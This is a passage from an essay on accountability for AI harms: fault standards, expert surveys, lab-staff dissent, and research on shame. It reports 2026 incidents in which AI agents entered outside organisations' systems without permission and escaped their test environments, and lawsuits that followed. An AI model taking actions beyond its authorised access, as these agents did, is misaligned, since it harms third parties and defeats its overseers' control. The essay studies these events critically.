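A few months later, Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a scheme with more categories. *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. Critch and Russell adapted the method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of possible failures whose branches together cover every case. They admit that covering every case is easy, since even sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do it. They chose to sort by accountability because it helps people see where new risks may come from and which policies might reduce them.

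"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" uses a decision tree to sort risks into six types. In one, called diffusion of responsibility, no single institution is mainly responsible for the harmful technology. The paper's real example is the 2010 flash crash, which trading programs from many different companies caused together. It also describes a hypothetical case in which employers use a free program to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start stealing. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests are fed back into the program as evidence that its predictions were right.

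When one institution did create the technology, the harm may be bigger or worse than its creators expected. As an example of the first, Critch and Russell imagine a company that generates artificial hate speech to train a filter and then accidentally leaks the whole collection. For the second, they imagine an email assistant that learns from whether people send the replies it suggests. People send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about the other person, so over several years it makes much of the population anxious and distrustful. Its creators later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

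Critch and Russell's next type is willful indifference, in which the creators don't care about the moral consequences. In their story, a company's automated system attracts users by getting existing users to cause each other problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor, unable to work out what the system is doing, finds no fault, and the company carries on. The last two types cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon.

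Four of the six types can therefore occur without a villain, and they call for different remedies. If responsibility is diffuse, somebody has to watch how different companies' systems interact, because no single company may be able to see the danger. If a company is indifferent, it needs rules it can't ignore and auditors who can understand its systems.

The scheme handles fault poorly because "worse than expected" depends on what the creators expected, not on what they should have expected. A company that ran careful trials of its email assistant would fall under the same heading as one that ran none, though only the second looks negligent. The scheme also has no obvious place for a developer who thinks a terrible outcome is fairly likely, worries about it sincerely, and goes ahead, since that developer isn't indifferent and wouldn't be surprised by the outcome. Joe Carlsmith described the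 leading labs in roughly these terms when he joined Anthropic, and pause campaigners care about this case most.

### Intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Lawyers have dealt with careless and worried people for centuries, and their categories cover both. The details vary by country and between criminal and civil cases, but the main standards are easy to apply to the invented case of the failed power grid, in which a chief executive cut a model's safety testing from ten weeks to four.

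Someone intends a harm if they act in order to cause it. Courts often also treat people as intending a result they knew was practically certain, whether or not they wanted it. Under this rule, a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo intends the passengers' deaths, even if he has nothing against them. The chief executive neither wanted the deaths nor knew they were practically certain, so she didn't intend them in either sense.

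Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Suppose the testers had told the chief executive after four weeks that the model sometimes closed alarms too early, and that they needed more time to find out how often. If she had released it anyway, she would have been reckless. The case would depend on what she knew, so a lawyer would want to see her emails. Judging executives by what they knew gives them a reason not to ask their testers awkward questions, but courts can treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge.

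Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the risk. A court compares what somebody did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. This partly answers the commenter who worried about researchers who don't feel reckless, because people can be negligent while believing they are being careful. The chief executive might honestly have believed that four weeks were enough, but her company had planned ten, and that plan would be good evidence of what reasonable care required.

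The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Since precautions rarely remove a risk completely, P is better read as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. Suppose six more weeks of testing would have cost the company $30 million in lost contracts and lowered the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The testing would have reduced expected losses by $50 million, so cutting it was negligent. If it would have lowered the chance by only half a percentage point, the reduction would have been $25 million, and by this formula the company was not negligent.

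Strict liability means that a company must pay for certain harms even if it was careful. Courts apply it to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The families would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, but they wouldn't have to prove what the chief executive knew or how much testing was enough. Strict liability comes closest to a no-villains framing that still costs the company money. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, without deciding whether anyone behaved badly. Ethics critics who want companies to answer for their products might accept that, but campaigners who want public condemnation probably wouldn't.

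Whatever the company did wrong must also have caused the harm, so a claim about the lost six weeks fails if the full tests would have missed the fault too. One commenter under Krueger's post argued more generally that the line between accidental and negligent is always a little political, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Lawyers can begin a case under several standards of liability. On 1 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harms it blamed on ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the grounds. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct". Florida could still win on another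 ground if it failed to prove what Altman knew.

For a catastrophe of the kind MIRI describes, awareness of the risk would be the easiest part of recklessness to prove. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic have both said publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is, so neither could easily claim that the danger hadn't occurred to him. Whether they are reckless therefore depends mainly on whether the risk is justified. Their best justification is that somebody worse would otherwise build the same technology. A driver in a street race can't escape blame by saying that another driver would have taken his place. But a lab could argue that its presence makes the race less dangerous, which the driver usually can't, and that claim would have to be judged on the evidence.

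Hand's formula doesn't settle that argument. If the loss is everyone's life, the formula justifies almost any precaution that reduces the chance of it even slightly, but it can't show whether stopping one lab would reduce the chance at all. Liability that applies only after the harm could cover a failed power grid, but nobody would be left to sue after extinction, so the rules have to apply to people who create the risk.

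### Whom experts hold responsible

Before a court can decide whether somebody took enough care, it has to decide who owed a duty of care. Experts on AI risk mostly agree on who that is, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In each new round, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, without names, and could revise their own answers. This method is meant to separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

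The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk they knew about, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts thought this group and AI users were the most vulnerable.

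The experts reached consensus on the developers' rating for most risks. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only if at least 90 percent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. Agreement was particularly strong for failures of AI systems and for malicious use. The result for malicious use is surprising, because the experts expected a great deal from developers even when a bad actor was involved. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, saying that platforms should bear most of the concern about misinformation even though individuals share it.

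This supports Krueger's view that good intentions don't end a developer's responsibility, but it doesn't show that any developer has behaved badly. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate responsibility for addressing a risk, using a single rating that combined who should act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm. A fire brigade would score highly on the first two for a fire it didn't start. In legal terms, the study is evidence that developers have a duty of care, but it doesn't establish whether they have breached it.

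The panel was also not a random sample. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 20 percent of them completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who specialise in a risk may take it more seriously than others. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data won't settle them.

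Saeri and colleagues worry that shared responsibility, which can provide several layers of defence, can also become an "accountability sink", in which everybody is responsible and nobody acts. They think competition makes this more likely, because a developer that slows down to work on safety bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. Competition also tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups that the experts trusted to restrain the danger could fail together. In Critch and Russell's account, responsibility is diffused among many companies whose systems interact, whereas here it could disappear even though nearly everyone agrees who has it.

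### How companies and critics described the same break-ins

The argument stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from leading labs entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In June, an OpenAI model researching spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. No company had asked for these intrusions, so they are good cases for examining whether unintended harm escapes accountability.

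The companies described the events mostly in terms of what the models had done. OpenAI said of the Australian website that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (quoted by Edison in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Reporting on the breaches Anthropic disclosed, Anadolu Agency attributed them to misconfigured tests. Calling the tests "misconfigured" concedes a mistake, but it makes the mistake sound like a wrong setting and leaves out who chose the setting and whether somebody should have checked it.

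In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport calls OpenAI's experiments "reckless" and its behaviour "negligent". He compares the experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport doesn't believe that companies like OpenAI can build a superintelligence, or that anyone knows how to, but he thinks their belief that they can makes them careless about the damage they do while trying. He judges the companies severely without accepting any of MIRI's claims about extinction or accusing anyone of wanting the break-in.

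One of his readers defended the tests, arguing that models can already work alone for long periods and that competitors, criminals or hostile governments will use that ability even if labs don't study it. That is a reason to run such tests, but Newport and Heidy Khlaaf objected to running them in a badly secured environment, which the reader's argument doesn't justify.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar criticism when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he dismisses the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

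Both descriptions can be true. Bonta doesn't claim that a human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's statement that nobody did doesn't settle whether somebody should have expected the attack. OpenAI's own sentence about undirected actions includes the words "without proper safeguards", which is close to what its critics say. OpenAI and its critics disagree about foresight, which depends on facts that a court can examine. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. "Reckless" will be the right word if the state can prove that people at OpenAI saw the signs and carried on, and "negligent" if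 they missed signs that a careful company would have noticed.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. This may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of target, but it is a weak defence against a charge of carelessness. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for the loss of barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs towing them lacked working radios that would have warned of it. Most tugs at the time carried no such radio, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every major lab already knew about the problem, it is also harder for any of them to say that they couldn't have foreseen it.

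### What followed by the end of November

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had written to Altman telling OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, though Axios reported that this had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI published a technical report and a separate independent one, and paused some of its training in August and again in September. Anthropic suspended some tests and some higher-risk training.

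At the end of September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This argument resembles the long-established rule that employers answer for what their employees do at work. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the case without merit.

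California followed in November with claims of unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large). Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted the break-in. The nuisance claim is especially relevant to catastrophic risk because Bonta can bring it before a disaster happens. He argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure and the public in danger, and he wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

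The court orders matter more than the fines. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, and it alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalty would be a little over $200,000, which some lab researchers earn in a few months. A court could count many more violations, but an order to secure and monitor every test would probably still cost OpenAI more. At the end of November, the suit was two weeks old and no court had ruled on the allegations.

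Australia shows how unintended harm can go unpunished. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Two months later, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI's agent had broken no current law and that the company was not expected to face any consequences. Albanese called the incident minor. The police had told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has examined whether existing law applied.

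Edison explains why a prosecution would be difficult. Besides harm, prosecutors would have to show that the company had left out reasonable precautions, ignored warning signs or broken a clearly defined duty. That is harder when an agent can do things its developers never programmed. Criminal law usually punishes people for what they knew or meant, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew what the model was doing on that day in June.

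In response, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory safety standards, a regulator that can impose large penalties, and work on a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe abroad, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors wanted or knew about the bribe. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The gun comparison suits negligence, since people expect anyone who handles a gun to check whether it is loaded.

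The timing of disclosure affected accountability at least as much as any choice of words, because the public cannot hold a company responsible for an incident it has never heard of. OpenAI learned of the Australian incident during an internal review in August. It told the agency that runs the website on 10 September, nearly three months after the event, through a public email address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra too. In the California case, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying an NBC News report, says that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents.

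OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says such a rule is now planned. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. That would help with Critch's worry that attacking companies for what they admit teaches them to admit less, because a company that admitted a breach would be better off than one that hid it.

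The claim that unintended harm escapes accountability is too strong. Officials investigated and sued within months, even though headlines called the agents rogue and OpenAI said no human had directed them. But a lawsuit is only an attempt to hold somebody responsible. In Australia, the government has so far only planned laws for future cases, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for this one.

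These results do not establish that the critics' language worked or that the companies' language did no damage. Testing either idea would require similar incidents that people described in different ways. Here every description circulated at once, so an attorney general could read about both rogue agents and reckless executives. Officials also had other reasons to act. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim and had itself reported the attack. Florida had sued OpenAI before the break-in, and by November at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot, so some attorneys general already had lawyers working on cases involving OpenAI.

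Comparing the cases doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI described both incidents as things its models had done without permission, yet California sued and Australia brought no charges. The difference may come from the available laws, the size of the break-ins or local politics. California was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but in November it sued only OpenAI. Anthropic's milder wording might have helped it, but so might the smaller number of incidents it had disclosed.

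## Does blame drive lab staff away or move them?

Scott Alexander and Andrew Critch expect condemnation to make lab staff defensive and end the conversations in which advocates might persuade them. Geoffrey Miller and Holly Elmore expect it to make it morally harder to stay, until some staff object, quit or tell the public what they have seen. The labs employ thousands of people, so each prediction is probably right about some of them. The same person can also resent an accusation and later act on it.

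### One researcher's answer

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied to Miller in the 2025 thread under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He said he was one of the people the stigma Miller wanted was supposed to deter, and wrote, "I doubt this tactic will be effective." By then the discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, and to whether someone who does terrible things for the sake of a career is evil. The Nazis had killed much of Barak's extended family, and he called the comparison abhorrent. He said it gave him no wish to talk to people who made it, whether or not they boycotted him. He added that the animal rights group PETA used similar tactics to promote veganism, without much success.

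Several people replied that Barak's taking offence didn't refute the charge. One argued that if the danger is even roughly as large as many safety advocates believe, lab staff are taking part in the greatest atrocity in history, and that Barak could follow this reasoning without accepting it. Another, who was also Jewish, thought it irresponsible to refuse to apply any lessons from that history to one's own conduct. Miller said that he and the heads of the labs agreed about the size of the risk, and that going ahead anyway was the radical position.

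Barak's critics were right that an accusation can be both offensive and true. But Barak had made a claim about what would work, and a true accusation can still fail to move its target. His reply supports the prediction that blame drives staff away, although he didn't leave. He said he followed the forum to hear other opinions and had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in advance, and after a complaint he rewrote one comment with less sarcasm. He refused a comparison with Nazis, which is an extreme form of blame. He may also be a poor judge of what would change his mind, as most people are.

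### A letter that accuses nobody

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints it in full. The signatories write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need a way to buy time, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

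The statement blames nobody and mentions no company or executive. It describes the obstacles as competition and a lack of technical and governance tools for slowing the whole industry at once.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A day later, Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,200. Zvi quotes an estimate, based on employee counts from LinkedIn, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind.

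Employees were unlikely to annoy their managers by signing the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and that both companies officially endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. They may have feared their managers despite the endorsement, or wanted to avoid abuse from strangers who want AI to develop faster.

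Defenders of the no-villains framing can point out that more than a thousand people signed the letter, which accused nobody. Zvi thinks each soft phrase won signatures. The drafters wrote "pace" where they could have written "pause", asked for tools to use later, and left out any explicit mention of extinction. Zvi would have liked stronger wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of support. Defenders may also be tempted to compare the letter with one from 2024 that accused the companies and had 13 signers, all current or former lab employees, six of them anonymous. Those employees complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning anybody except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues", as The Hill reported.

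Miller and Elmore can explain the same letter differently. After years of protests and criticism, over a thousand people asked a government for the means to restrain their own employers, as you would expect if their jobs had begun to trouble them. Events could also explain the letter without either theory, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about two weeks earlier and models had become far more capable since 2024. Telling these explanations apart would have required sending half the staff a version of the letter that named culprits.

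The soft wording drew criticism from Nate Soares, who went through the statement clause by clause and objected most to its cheerful opening. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He returned to his comparison with bridge engineers, saying it would look bad for them to open a joint statement about a similarly disputed bridge by praising the better commutes. He was glad the statement existed, but he wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", and his colleague Dean Ball said that failing to plan for a slowdown "would be negligent".

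Lab staff will also sign letters that assign blame, at least when the people blamed work elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees accused government officials of pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military uses. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter suggests that many of the signers don't object to blame in general. Like most people, they may find it easier to blame outsiders than colleagues.

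### Why people left

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In his letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he had only wanted to say an honest and loving goodbye, and hadn't expected so many people to share the letter. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had left both Anthropic and OpenAI within about a week.

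When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that would have begun to vest after six. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that anyone under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners.

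Two of the people he was accusing agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", and Samuel Marks published his own thread about why companies keep building systems they fear. Nolan points out that earlier resignations hadn't drawn this kind of public support from current staff. This episode is the best example of blame prompting dissent at a lab, but the accuser was a colleague who had just given up a lot of money, and he described his co-workers as people who understood the risk.

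Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, is gentler still. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer sure that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He writes that the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks the trouble starts there, because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals see keeping it ahead as altruistic and any precaution that might lose it the lead as harmful. Zarkesh had these doubts when he left, but they grew much stronger over three months and hundreds of conversations with people outside. That is some evidence for Alexander and Critch's view that contact matters, although most of the contact took place only after he left.

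Other former employees describe losing faith in their leaders. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their reasons included fear of losing control of the technology and opposition to military work. The commentary argues that they had known about the danger from the start, and that some had joined because of it, but that they later lost trust in the companies. They complained that managers listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them.

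By November, staff who hadn't left were asking similar questions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some employees thought their companies' unreleased systems were becoming too powerful to ever release safely, and suspected their leaders cared too much about winning to mind. Some wanted all training of new models to stop. Wright's article appeared under the line "Are we the baddies?", which is roughly the question Miller wants lab staff to ask.

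In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, says critics have power over the companies because the companies are afraid that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, and skilled people are hard to hire and keep. He thinks criticism has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, partly because many employees want to do the right thing. His own complaints concern particular acts. For example, he attacked Anthropic for quietly promoting a draft law under which a government order to stop a dangerous training run would expire after 45 days.

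Wealth and belief in their work make staff harder to shame. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that after the company's share listing in November, nearly all of its roughly 5,300 employees were millionaires. It also cites a former employee as saying that many of them believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so consider it responsible for the company to gain more power. That belief can help them withstand a lot of criticism, but it also gives an accuser something to appeal to, since someone who never cared about doing good has no reason to mind falling short.

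### Speaking out without leaving

Most safety researchers at the labs neither resign nor campaign. In another 2025 thread, people argued over whether these researchers should say publicly that they would prefer a worldwide halt. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, thought this would be a mistake for him. He doubted that a ban was politically possible, and he expected to lose influence inside the company if anyone noticed his statement. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, and he was sure this had already happened to some extent after the safety departures at OpenAI. He wasn't worried that Google would fire people for one blunt remark, which might turn them into martyrs.

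Soares replied that politicians look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real. He wrote that there is a huge difference between a lab that talks about risk and one that asks the government to shut down every lab, including itself. He had heard elected officials remark that labs weren't making such requests. He thought researchers could mention in passing that the race was a bad idea, without spending whole interviews attacking their employers. If a company then stopped them from appearing in public, he thought they should leave and say why. He guessed that even a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

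Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly at OpenAI, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed. Looking back, he often could not identify anything specific worth fearing. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that people could express such views inside the company with little social penalty, though this might not be true elsewhere. The employee thought a decades-long moratorium would be better than the present course, but stayed because it seemed valuable for Anthropic in particular to have influence.

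Nanda wrote that he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees asked for everyone to be shut down. A year later he signed "Pacing the Frontier" with over a thousand others, and said he was glad that the labs agreed. The later statement asked for much less and had the companies' approval, so it doesn't prove him wrong. Hubinger is better evidence for Soares, since he is not known to have lost his job over his blunt public warning. But Hubinger works at Anthropic, where managers say such things themselves, so his experience is a poor guide to what would happen at Google.

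### Has influence from within failed?

The critics' best evidence is how far the labs have moved from their original plans. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing forward was desirable. Thousands of conscientious people worked there during this shift. Some critics also argue that safety researchers make matters worse, because their techniques help turn unreliable models into products and their presence helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

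One such critic spent months asking 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, to stop advertising jobs at the labs. It took down one software engineering post and kept most of the others. A staff member replied that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers. A commenter gave the simpler defence that somebody will do the job anyway. Colleagues tend to converge in their beliefs, so a lab where nobody argues that the technology could kill people will probably be more careless. This commenter thought engineers who build the models might be more persuasive than safety specialists, whom people expect to worry. Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, later fitted this description, but he drew wide attention because he quit.

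Staff pressure had some effect in 2026. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly because employees were concerned, including those behind the July statement. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Staff may therefore have influenced when and how the company proceeded without changing its direction. The break-ins would also have put pressure on the companies even if no employee had complained.

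A lone researcher who objects is easy to ignore or replace, so Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that staff organise. American law already gives two employees who act together over working conditions some protection against being fired, and many safety questions, such as the size of a safety team, are also workplace questions. Good researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate with a dozen of them even if the law didn't require it. Staff at rival labs could also agree to refuse the same dangerous work, whereas a similar deal between their employers might break competition law. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers as already leading a revolt at their companies. Organisers need colleagues to join them, so they have a practical reason not to call those colleagues evil.

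### Experiments on criticism and shame

Psychologists and criminologists have tested parts of both predictions, but none of their experiments involved lab staff. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups From the Inside and the Outside*, had Australians read criticism of Australians. Readers were more defensive when the critic was foreign than when the critic was Australian, and no less defensive if the foreigner had lived in Australia. The difference depended largely on whether readers thought the critic meant to be constructive. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2013), Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor found that good arguments helped insider critics but made little difference for outsiders. This would help explain why Hubinger agreed with Coxon while Barak rejected Miller, though Miller's words were also much harsher.

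Those studies measured what people thought of a critic, but *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2017) measured behaviour. Munger found 242 white men who had used a racist slur to harass people on Twitter, and used accounts he controlled to tell most of them that such language hurt real people. The accounts appeared to belong to either white or black men, with either many followers or very few. Only the accounts of apparently white men with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Together, the roughly 50 men they reproached used it an estimated 186 fewer times over the following month. By analogy, a respected lab researcher might influence other researchers more than a protester with the same message would.

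People can also dislike a critic and change anyway. *Standing Up for a Change* (Czopp, Monteith and Mark, 2006) reports three experiments in which someone confronted participants who had just given stereotyped answers about black people. Participants felt bad about themselves and disliked the person who confronted them, especially if that person was hostile. But they gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards, and hostile confrontation worked about as well as mild confrontation. This is the best experimental support for Miller, because it means Barak's anger doesn't show that blame has failed. However, changing an answer a few minutes later is easy, while leaving a lab can cost millions of dollars. Lab staff can also avoid a critic by closing a web page, which the participants couldn't do.

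The effect of shame seems to depend on whether people can repair what they did. *When Is Shame Linked to Constructive Approach Orientation?* (Leach and Cidam, 2015) combined 90 samples totaling about 12,000 people. Shame was associated with more attempts to help or improve when people could still put the failure right, and with fewer when they couldn't. This finding supports promising lab staff a way back, as Miller and Elmore both do. But Miller wants the ostracism to come first, and people who have endured months of it may not believe the promise.

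Criminologists have tested a similar idea. John Braithwaite distinguished between shaming that condemns an act and then welcomes the person back, and shaming that casts the person out. Police in Canberra applied this distinction by holding conferences where offenders, supported by family and friends, faced the harm they had done and agreed how to repair it. *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments* (Sherman, Strang and Woods, 2000) compared offenders assigned at random to a conference or to court. Young violent offenders sent to a conference committed 38 fewer offences a year per 100 people than those sent to court. Among 900 drink-drivers, the conference group committed about six more per 100 people. A review of ten trials by Strang and colleagues (2013), covering 1,879 offenders whose crimes had a victim, found that conferences reduced reoffending by a modest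 average of about 0.16 standard deviations.

Drink-drivers are the group most like lab staff, because most of them had risked other people's lives but hadn't yet hurt anyone. There was no victim for them to face at a conference. Advocates who talk to lab researchers about extinction have the same difficulty, since they can't bring an injured person into the room.

### What pilots report and what they keep quiet

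Critch's worry that attacks on candid companies will make them less candid has a counterpart in aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the other airline.

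The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal, or led to an accident. Denmark introduced a similar protection for air traffic controllers in 2001. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, so controllers had evidently been keeping most of their mistakes to themselves.

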